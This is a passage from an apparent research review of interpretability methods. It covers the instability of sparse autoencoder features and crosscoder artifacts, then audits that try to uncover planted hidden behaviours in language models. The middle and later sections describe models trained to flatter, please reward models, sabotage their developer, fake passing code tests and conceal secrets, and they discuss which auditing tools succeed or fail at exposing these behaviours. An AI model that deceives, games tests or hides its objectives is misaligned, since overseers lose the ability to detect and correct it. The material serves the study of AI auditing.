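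Many of the unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865 out of 1, but the feature matched to it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A good label is therefore weak evidence that a second run would find the same feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model really uses.

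Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features reappear. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights, and calculated how often each feature had a close match in the other 95. About 52% of features were *stable*, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were *unstable* and reappeared in 5% or fewer. The proportions depended on the design of the SAE:

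| SAE design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a size penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

In this comparison, the designs that reconstructed the activations better were less stable. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK features were still unstable with ten times as much text.

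Removing the unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. The unstable features' labels tended to describe word fragments or punctuation. Stability also distinguished a trained GPT-2 from a random one, whereas label scores often fail to do so.

A feature can be unstable without being an error. Suppose that part of an activation is a point on a map, 3 km east and 4 km north. Someone who uses north-east and north-west as axes would describe the same point as about 4.9 km north-east and 0.7 km north-west. If most points lay exactly east or exactly north, the first set of axes would be better, because most points would need only one number. But if the points are scattered in every direction, neither set may be better, and an SAE could learn either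 one, depending on its initialization. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that concepts that span several dimensions can have several valid sets of SAE features for this reason.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial activations built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 on nearly every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs found roughly the same plane. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same space. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the space took up around 60% of the available dimensions, so even a random direction would have about 60% of its squared length there. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

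Another response is to look for a method that gives the same answer on every run. An ordinary SAE calculates its feature values in a single step. Choi and colleagues instead search for the best values for each input before every update to the directions, and penalise features that are active together and point in similar directions. Across four vision and language models, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs was 0.84, which was 17.6% higher than the average of six existing designs but only 1.9% higher than the best one. The correlation between feature values improved more, by 13.3% over the best existing design. On artificial data, methods that were more consistent also recovered more of the true features. But consistency isn't enough by itself, since a method that returned the same list of features for every network would be perfectly consistent.

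### Concepts that a design cannot find

An SAE cannot isolate some concepts, whatever seed it is trained with. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows how the formula that activates the SAE's features imposes this limit. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active on input x when w·x + b > 0, where w and b are learned, so the inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

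Suppose a network represents temperature along a line, with cold weather at −1, mild weather at 0 and hot weather at 1. A ReLU feature can be active above some point or below it, so no feature can be active on mild weather without also being active on cold or hot weather. The SAE could still represent mild weather by two features being active together, but an investigator who labels features one at a time would miss this.

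Hindupur and colleagues tested this with clusters of points in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if the feature is active on every point in a cluster and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never more than 0.5 on a cluster that no line could separate. TopK SAEs have a different limitation, because they use the same number of features, k, for every input. When the clusters varied from 6 to 126 dimensions, a TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only if k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster had.

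They also built an SAE called SpaDE, which activates features according to an input's distance from a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. Its features were also the best match for parts of speech in a small language model and classes of photographs in a vision model. However, SpaDE relies on the assumption that distance separates concepts, and these tests suited that assumption because the artificial concepts were compact clouds of points and the real ones were mutually exclusive categories. The tests show that the older designs miss some concepts, but we should expect SpaDE to miss others.

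Explanations in terms of labelled objects also rest on the assumption that the network learns the objects first and uses them to recognise the scene. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiments, a method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but all five were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This doesn't prove that the network ignores the objects, but it makes the explanation much less plausible.

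### How a penalty made shared features look new

The clearest case of an assumption producing a false finding is an error that researchers can trace to one term in a formula. A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on two models at once, usually a base language model and the chat model made from it. Each feature has a single activation but two directions, one for each model. If a feature's base direction has zero length, chat training appears to have introduced the concept. Lindsey and others found such "chat-only" features in 2024.

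In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show that the training penalty can make shared concepts appear as chat-only features. The penalty on a feature is its activation multiplied by the sum of the lengths of its two directions.

The first is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 and the concept contributes an amount a to a model. Ignoring other features, the crosscoder chooses a length c for that model's direction by minimising

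(a − c)² + λc,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The best choice is c = a − λ/2, or zero if a is smaller than λ/2. Now let λ be 0.5, and suppose the concept contributes 1 to the chat model and 0.2 to the base model. The chat direction gets a length of 0.75 and the base direction gets a length of 0. The concept is weaker in the base model, but the crosscoder reports it as absent.

*Latent decoupling* can happen even if the concept is equally strong in both models. A shared feature with an activation of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. The crosscoder could instead learn a chat-only feature and a base-only feature, each with a penalty of 1. The total is the same, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with both features pointing in exactly the same direction.

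Minder and colleagues check a chat-only feature by finding the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations and dividing this by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, to identify which of the two problems has occurred. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed the check. They then trained a crosscoder that limits the number of active features and does not penalise length. Splitting a shared concept into two features now uses up two of the limited places, so training favours keeping it as one. Most of the new crosscoder's chat-only features passed the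 check.

Minder and colleagues also added features from the chat model to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far its word probabilities were from the real chat model's. In the new crosscoder, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific by length reduced the difference by 50% near the start of a response, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the half that looked most chat-specific did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. When they added all the features, both crosscoders reduced the difference by about 78%. The standard crosscoder had therefore captured the difference between the models about as well as the new one, but it misidentified which features belonged to only one of them.

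Even the new crosscoder can't show that chat training created a concept, because it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different circumstances.

### Is agreement enough?

Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in crosscoders that another group had trained independently. Both groups had used the same penalty, so agreement between their results would not have been independent confirmation.

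A second method adds less evidence if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each of two methods classifies a concept as new with probability 0.9 if it is new and 0.1 if it isn't. If their errors are independent and both classify the concept as new, the odds that it is new are multiplied by 9 × 9 = 81. If a shared assumption makes them always give the same answer, the odds are multiplied by only 9, the same as with one method alone.

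Shared choices can be hard to notice. Balagansky and others matched SAE features between adjacent layers of Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind the collection that every SAE in it had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this. Bolukbasi and colleagues' two annotators agreed in 92% of cases on whether a neuron's top sentences had a pattern. But both were reading the same ten sentences, so their agreement isn't evidence of what other sentences would have shown.

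Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory of when SAEs should agree. They assume that a model's representation of a text is the sum of a small number of directions, drawn from a much larger fixed set of "atoms". They prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of these atoms, starting with the most common. An SAE that is too small will find only some of them, and which ones it finds will depend on its training text. The theory can therefore accommodate much of the variation that others have found. It also makes three predictions:

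1. Many features of a small SAE should appear in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.
3. Very large SAEs should recover both broad features and their narrower subtypes.

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that doesn't look for sparse directions, never shared more than 15% across texts and usually shared almost none, so similarity between the texts probably doesn't explain all of the SAEs' overlap.

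The third prediction was the riskiest, because researchers had seen broad features break up as SAEs grew and expected this to continue. In one test, a small SAE had a feature for texts beginning with "a". A medium-sized SAE had features only for narrower groups, such as texts beginning with "ab" or "ap". The largest SAE had both the broad feature and the narrow ones. But the broad feature no longer disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features at once as the largest. They suggest that too tight a limit on active features may be the main reason broad features break up.

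This is good evidence that SAEs find something more than accidents of the seed and the text, but it less clearly supports atoms. The first two predictions use the word "many" without giving a number, and the theorem guarantees very little. For example, if the r-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/r^1.5, the number of atoms guaranteed grows only with the cube root of the SAE's size. For an SAE of size 4,096, that is 16 times a constant the theorem doesn't specify. A result of 70% is a success, but it is hard to say how low a result would have counted as a failure. All the SAEs also shared a design and its assumption of sparsity, which could explain some of the agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues' random GPT-2 eases this concern a little, because the design they used produced few stable features when the model had learned nothing. Nobody yet knows whether the predictions hold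 for the inner layers of a language model that writes text.

### What disagreement shows

When two methods or runs give different results, at least one may be wrong, or the results may be different descriptions of the same thing. For example, neuron 239 can respond most to pool tables among the ADE20k photographs and most to horses among the Pascal ones. These two labels conflict only if someone takes them to hold for photographs in general.

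The crosscoder, by contrast, was used to claim that some concepts were absent from the base model. Such a claim is false if the concept is present at a fifth of the strength, and a direct measurement showed that many of these claims were false.

With SAE features, the answer often depends on how much the investigator wants to claim. In a vision model, Choi and colleagues found that one ReLU feature for beer bottles corresponded to five features in their own method, including ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Both descriptions could be accurate, just as a map can show a city or its districts. But if one investigator says the network has a single unit for beer bottles and another says it has five, they disagree, and the features alone aren't enough to tell who is right.

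Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice to study, say, a neuron, a feature or a whole population of neurons as a hypothesis, and looking for whatever stays the same as conditions change. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that a space can be reproducible even when the features within it are not. This seems like good advice as long as the method's own assumptions are also varied, since otherwise what stays the same may be one of those assumptions.

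If a feature appears in only one run out of nine, the investigator can still report that certain texts share a direction, and she can test this on new texts. But she shouldn't call the direction one of the network's own units, because with another seed she would probably have named a different one.

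## Planted facts: can the tool find what was hidden from the investigator?

Comparing one SAE with another can show whether two runs agree, but not whether either is right, because nobody knows which units the network uses. An evaluator can get around this by training a *planted fact* into a model, such as a rule that any photograph containing a red collar gets the label "rabbit". An investigator who doesn't know about the rule examines the model with an interpretability tool and reports what she finds, and the evaluator compares her report with the planted fact. The tool's *uplift* is how much more accurate she is with it than she would have been without it.

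The collar is use-novel for the investigator, since she can't have built her hypothesis to fit a fact she didn't know. The evaluator already knew about it, so if she finds it, her success mainly supports her method. That support is limited because he picked a fact that has a name in English, which suits any tool that returns English labels. He also knows what the network does but not how it does it. If she reports that unit 40 detects collars and that the network relies on it, he can check her finding about the collar but not her claims about the unit.

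### Triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this design in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They asked why interpretability tools had found so few faults that people didn't already know about. Part of their answer was that most tools analyse a network on a particular dataset, and so can describe only how it responds to features in that dataset. Someone who has only shelter photographs cannot learn from them what the network does with a fork, and someone who has photographs of forks can see how the network labels them without an interpretability tool. Casper and colleagues were more hopeful about *feature synthesis* methods, such as feature visualisation, which construct an input from scratch to produce a chosen response.

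To compare the two approaches, they planted 12 associations, known as trojans, in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji anywhere in the picture, which made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles, such as redrawing the photograph in the texture of elephant skin, which made it answer "ice cream". The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made it answer "cicada". The patches worked at least 92% of the time and the styles at least 82%, but the objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

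Casper and colleagues made the test easier for 16 attribution methods by running them on images that already contained a patch. A good attribution map should highlight the patch, so they measured how well each map matched the patch's location. Most of the methods did little better, if at all, than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

They then tested nine synthesis methods, two of them new. For each trigger, they showed people the ten best images from a method and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. A hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine together. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method's images let people pick correctly more than 50% of the time on average, and none worked on the style triggers. People did best with the combined images, but the difference was not statistically significant.

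The list of options makes the investigator's task much easier. She only has to decide that a picture looks more like a fork than like seven other things, rather than think of a fork herself. Suppose a synthesised image shows only that the trigger is round, and two of the eight options are round. People guessing between those two will be right half the time, which is as good as the best method's result. Without the list, they could have reported only "something round".

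This makes the failure on styles more striking, because people had the right answer in front of them and the images still didn't help them find it. Casper and colleagues are cautious about such failures because they tested only 12 triggers with one survey format. They also warn that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be much harder to find.

### Blind audits of a language model

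A more demanding test gives the investigator no list. Marks and others ran one in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and asked four teams who didn't know this objective to investigate. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). SAEs were one of several techniques in the test, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting active features.

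This is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective without a list of candidates. It is weaker evidence for any particular tool, because only four teams took part and they used several techniques. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, since they now know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* deals with this by replacing the people with AI agents, which the evaluator can restart from the same point any number of times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. The rate rose to 42% when many agents ran in parallel and an outer process combined their findings. If ten independent agents each had a 13% chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%, but someone would still have to recognise which of the ten reports was right.

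Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were both key to winning, so success was partly due to a tool that doesn't look inside the network. Anthropic also used this game to develop the agents it was testing, and acknowledges that the results may be unrepresentative as a result.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test from versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two kinds of further training to make the model less likely to reveal the behaviour when asked. Combining the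 14 behaviours with the two ways of instilling them and the two kinds of further training gives 56 models.

The investigator is an AI agent that is told there is a hidden behaviour but not what it is. It can always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has another tool. It submits ten guesses, and a language model given the answer judges whether any of them is right. The agent investigates every model 16 times in each configuration, so each configuration's overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

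| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the text that goes into and comes out of the model. In text completion the model continues a piece of raw text, in user sampling it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling the agent chooses the first words of the model's reply. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. The same was true of the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a network into the words the network would predict if it stopped there. The strongest tools that used activations, activation oracles and one form of steering, helped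 mainly on the models that were easiest to audit. On the models with the more effective training against disclosure, tools of this kind made the agent slightly worse on average than chat alone.

The best tool succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. Text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents, but improved results much less on those trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about a behaviour is likely to produce similar documents when it continues raw text.

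Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models, covering six of the behaviours, for developing the tools. This was sensible, but the published results seem to include those 12 models. The result for one of the six behaviours, deferring to users who are wrong, covers 64 runs, 16 on each of all four models with that behaviour.

The paper's main example of SAEs helping also comes from one of the 12. That model expresses scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could see SAE features, some of which concerned AI governance. The behaviour was use-novel for the agent, but it wasn't for the tool if the researchers had adjusted the tool on that model. An SAE also wasn't necessary, since activation oracles led to success in 14 runs and two of the prompt-only tools led to success in 15.

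### Evidence that the agent could not use

While developing their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues asked a language model that knew the hidden behaviour whether each tool's output was informative about it. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, which they call a *tool-to-agent gap*.

One model, for instance, faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were close to the hidden behaviour, but the agents that saw them asked general questions about puzzles and coding. In other cases the agents ignored the tool, and they never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering towards honesty often made a model report faults it didn't have, and the agents wasted time investigating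 them.

A tool can therefore return something true without improving the agent's performance. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that much stronger ones have since surpassed. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

But the gap might also mean that the check was too generous. Someone who already knows that a model fakes programming solutions will pick out the programming features from a long list and ignore the rest. This is accommodation, because the judge fits the tool's output to a known answer. The agent has to decide which features matter without knowing the answer. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this when they scored words that the logit lens returned. They applied the judge for one planted fact to models with a different fact, to see how much it would wrongly mark as relevant. Many of the real logit-lens scores were below this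 baseline.

### What ten guesses allow

If each of ten guesses were independently right with probability q, the agent would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

A success rate of 35.5% then corresponds to q of about 4%, and 58.0% to about 8%. Real guesses aren't independent or equally good, but the calculation shows how inaccurate the individual statements could be. An agent that scores a success may have made one true statement and nine false ones without indicating which is true, and outside the test nobody would be there to pick it out.

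An agent could also do fairly well without learning anything about the model it is investigating. If it submitted the same ten familiar chatbot faults every time, it would succeed on some of the models, because the list of 14 includes familiar faults such as flattery and self-promotion.

The comparison between tools is still valid despite these problems, because the agent with only chat also gets ten guesses. The 22.5 points that the best tool added are a real improvement on this test. But 58.0% is not the share of the agent's statements that were true. A guess scored as wrong may still be true, because Llama may have had faults of its own that the researchers neither planted nor removed.

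Testing an investigator on models with nothing planted would show how often they raise a false alarm. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that included such models. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag two benign ones. Tossing a coin for each model would give that result one time in 32. But the saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing, so the result is only weak evidence that an audit would catch subtler behaviours.

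In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used a different control. They trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's gender, without stating it, and gave an AI auditor the output of the logit lens or an SAE. On ordinary prompts, this usually improved the auditor's guesses. The same kind of output from the original model, which had no secret, generally didn't help, so the improvement came from something the training had added and not just from the extra text. But on direct questions about the secret, the best techniques again needed no access to activations. Supplying the first words of the model's reply let the auditor find the secret more than 90% of the time for two of the three kinds of secret.

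### Scoring predictions instead of guesses

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) replaced the guess with a set of predictions. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed attributes. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses between one and four of the attributes. An AI agent sees ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output on the same ten cases, and writes down what it thinks the rule is. A second language model uses that rule to predict the trained model's decisions in 90 new cases. A vague rule like "it has something to do with the price" won't score well, because it can't be used to predict which cars the model would buy.

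The design also separates what a tool adds from what the investigator could have learned by asking. A third of the models explain their rule truthfully, a third have no training in explaining it, and a third give a confident explanation based on the wrong attributes. Let D be the ten decisions, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

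√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the amount of information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give. If the explanation already reveals the rule, I is zero and no tool can help, however accurate it is. This is close to a mathematical version of the condition that cheaper evidence had not already given the result.

The table shows the average accuracy on new cases.

| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | Misleading |
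|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, an attribution method, helped whether or not the model explained itself, although a truthful explanation helped more. SAE features and the logit lens did not reliably help. On rules with four attributes, every method scored between 57% and 61%, hardly better than always giving the more common answer, which could be right up to 60% of the time.

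Zhong and colleagues also looked at why most of the tools failed. Whether the rule used an attribute explained about 56% of the variation in that attribute's score with relevance patching, but only about 2% with the logit lens. Another 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which attribute was being scored. The logit lens mostly reflected what was in the input, much as some attribution maps reflect the outlines in a photograph.

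### Traces of narrow training

The most serious objection to planted facts is that planting one leaves marks that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models that other researchers might use for such evaluations. The planted material included secret words, a love of cats, risky financial advice and false facts about baking.

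They ran each model, and the version from before the planting, on 10,000 random pieces of web text. At each of the first five positions in the text, they averaged the difference in activations,

δ = average of (activation after planting − activation before planting).

Although the texts had nothing to do with the planted material, when the researchers translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to that material. When they added a multiple of δ to a model's activations as it wrote, the model produced text like its training data. For example, a model trained on false baking facts responded to a request for a joke with what looked like the start of a baking manual.

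An AI agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent with the results but no prompts identified it for 82%, and an agent with 50 prompts but without the results identified it for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. As evidence, they found that removing the direction δ from the activations made the models worse at predicting the planted material and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. They also found that broad training to make a chat assistant left little or no such trace.

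The 91% is therefore a real success at finding out what a model's training was about. But a method that succeeds because the model represents baking on every input could fail completely on a behaviour that came from broad training. The method also needs a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, which an investigator may not have.

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing unrelated text into the training. Even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the mixing also made some models learn the planted facts less well. Cywiński and colleagues started mixing in unrelated conversations after an early draft in which, they report, their tools for reading activations were unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word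 test of activation oracles also used models with a planted secret, so it is hard to know how well the result would carry over to other secrets.

### The same fact planted in different ways

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated text doesn't reliably solve the problem. They built 61 models from two small language models, using three harmless planted facts: a set of false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They planted each fact by seven methods, which differed in the kind of training, the form of the data and whether they mixed in unrelated text.

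A model that shows a behaviour more often is easier to investigate, so the researchers adjusted the training until the model versions for each planted fact showed the behaviour about equally often. Most versions had rates within six percentage points of a reference version. If the tools measured only the planted fact, they should have scored about the same on every version.

The scores varied widely, and the ranking of planting methods changed with the fact, the tool and the underlying language model. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing in unrelated text substantially lowered the tool's accuracy twice, substantially raised it twice and made little difference four times. Blending the planted fact into an ordinary stage of the model's training often made it harder to find. Training a fresh model on the answers of one that already had the fact usually had the same effect. The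 oracles' average accuracy was 16.3% on models trained this way and 41.1% on the others. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the variation wasn't just noise, though the researchers could check this for only one of the facts.

The mix of planting methods can change how tools rank as well as their absolute scores. Suppose tool A finds 60% of facts planted with documents and 20% of those planted with conversations, while tool B finds 40% of each. On a benchmark with three models trained on documents for every one trained on conversations, A beats B by 50% to 40%. If the proportions are reversed, B beats A by 40% to 30%. Neither result shows which tool would do better on a behaviour that nobody planted. AuditBench handles this better than most benchmarks because it used four combinations of training. Its average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest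 combination and 22.2% on the hardest.

Planted facts may not always be too easy to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured how far planted models had drifted from their originals in general knowledge, quality of conversation and style of reasoning. Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the planted fact when the model had kept more of its general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76), so heavy-handed planting seems to have made the fact harder for this tool to read. In Wang and colleagues' own models, which have planted biases in medical reasoning, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Models with a racial bias revealed more when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while models with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their quality of conversation. These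 are only correlations, but they suggest that no single discount would convert a score on planted facts into a score on natural ones.

### What a known answer makes possible

The main reply to these objections is that an evaluator who knows the answer can count what the investigator missed. Someone examining an ordinary model can test each thing she finds, but she has no list of what she missed. Because Sheshadri and colleagues know what they planted, they can report that the agent failed in 42% of runs even with the best tool. Anthropic makes the same case for planting behaviours but concedes that the planted ones may not resemble those in real models.

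Zhong and colleagues add that failures are informative even when the test is artificial. Their rules are short, every attribute has a name, and the agent sees the inputs laid out, so they argue that a tool that can't help there is unlikely to help with a harder problem. This is plausible, but it assumes that the artificial problem is easier for the tool. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the logit lens may sometimes fail because the planting damaged the model.

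SAEs gave little benefit in AuditBench and none in Pando, and Szablewski and colleagues left them out of their main results after finding little usable signal. These failures are harder to dismiss because they recur across different facts and different ways of planting them. Cywiński and colleagues did get some benefit from SAEs, as did some of the teams in the game that Marks and others ran. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that current SAEs don't much help an AI agent looking for a planted behaviour. They also weaken Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are most useful when nobody can name the concept beforehand, since the agent in AuditBench couldn't name it either.

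Successes are harder to generalise, because a tool may have found a trace of the planting that no natural behaviour would leave. A success still shows that the tool can reveal something true that the investigator didn't know, which a plausible label alone doesn't show. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls it unclear whether uplift on planted behaviours transfers to natural ones, and settling that requires tests on behaviour that nobody planted.

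## Tests on natural behaviour: does the tool help predict what the model will do?

When nobody has planted a behaviour in a model, an evaluator has no known answer to compare an investigator's report with, but can still change the input and see what the model does. Suppose the investigator reports that a unit responded to a photograph because of the dog in it. The evaluator can replace the dog with a horse, keep the background the same, and check whether the response falls as the explanation implies.

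### Predicting answers to altered questions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied this test to language models that explain their own answers. Under their standard, *counterfactual simulatability*, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the model will do on altered versions of the input. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" too. If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model's answer, even though not all birds can fly.

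They measure precision and generality. *Precision* is how often the reader correctly predicts the model's answer to an altered question, counting only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between those questions, so an explanation that covers only close copies of the original question scores low.

On yes-or-no factual questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people rated the explanations. For example, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. It then denied that pork belly would be hard to find there. The explanation is sensible, but a reader who relied on it would wrongly predict GPT-4's answer about pork belly.

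A reader who knows that GPT-4 is usually right can predict many of its answers without an explanation, so a precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore collects predictions with and without the explanation. The difference is the explanation's uplift.

Improved predictions of this kind don't show that an explanation describes the model's internal steps. A failure to improve predictions is more informative, because if an explanation doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do on any altered input, it is hard to say what it has explained.

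### Natural language autoencoders

Some of the explanations that most need such a test come from activation verbalisers. Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, which limits what anyone can train them on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a verbaliser that needs no known answers. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) uses three copies of a language model:

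1. The target model reads a text and computes an activation h at one layer.
2. The verbaliser receives h in the place where a word would normally enter the network, and writes a description z of four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor reads only z and computes an estimate ĥ of the activation.

Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor together to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

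FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives 0 and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require z to be true, or even readable. When the researchers started with plain copies of the target model, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so they first trained it to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text that had produced each activation. The prompt for these summaries asked Claude to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that it "deliberately leads the witness". This first stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. A penalty then limits how far the verbaliser drifts from the style it has learned.

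The form of an NLA's findings therefore comes from Claude's guesses about what language models think, and some of the content may too. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by starting some NLAs from deliberately bad guesses. It counted an explanation as plausible if it was true of the text, such as "about dogs" for a passage on greyhounds. Training for reconstruction raised the share of plausible explanations in these NLAs only from 0.08% to 0.7%. In NLAs that started from the usual guesses, the share fell from 21% to 7.6%. If larger models behave the same way, NLA explanations are plausible mostly because of the guesses the NLAs start from.

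### Why good reconstruction need not mean a true description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor only needs a description that identifies the activation, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing her. Picking out one activation from a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a few words can carry that much whatever they mean. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Chalnev, who independently developed much the same method and whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show that the round trip from activation to description and back worked, "not that the descriptions are good". Simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

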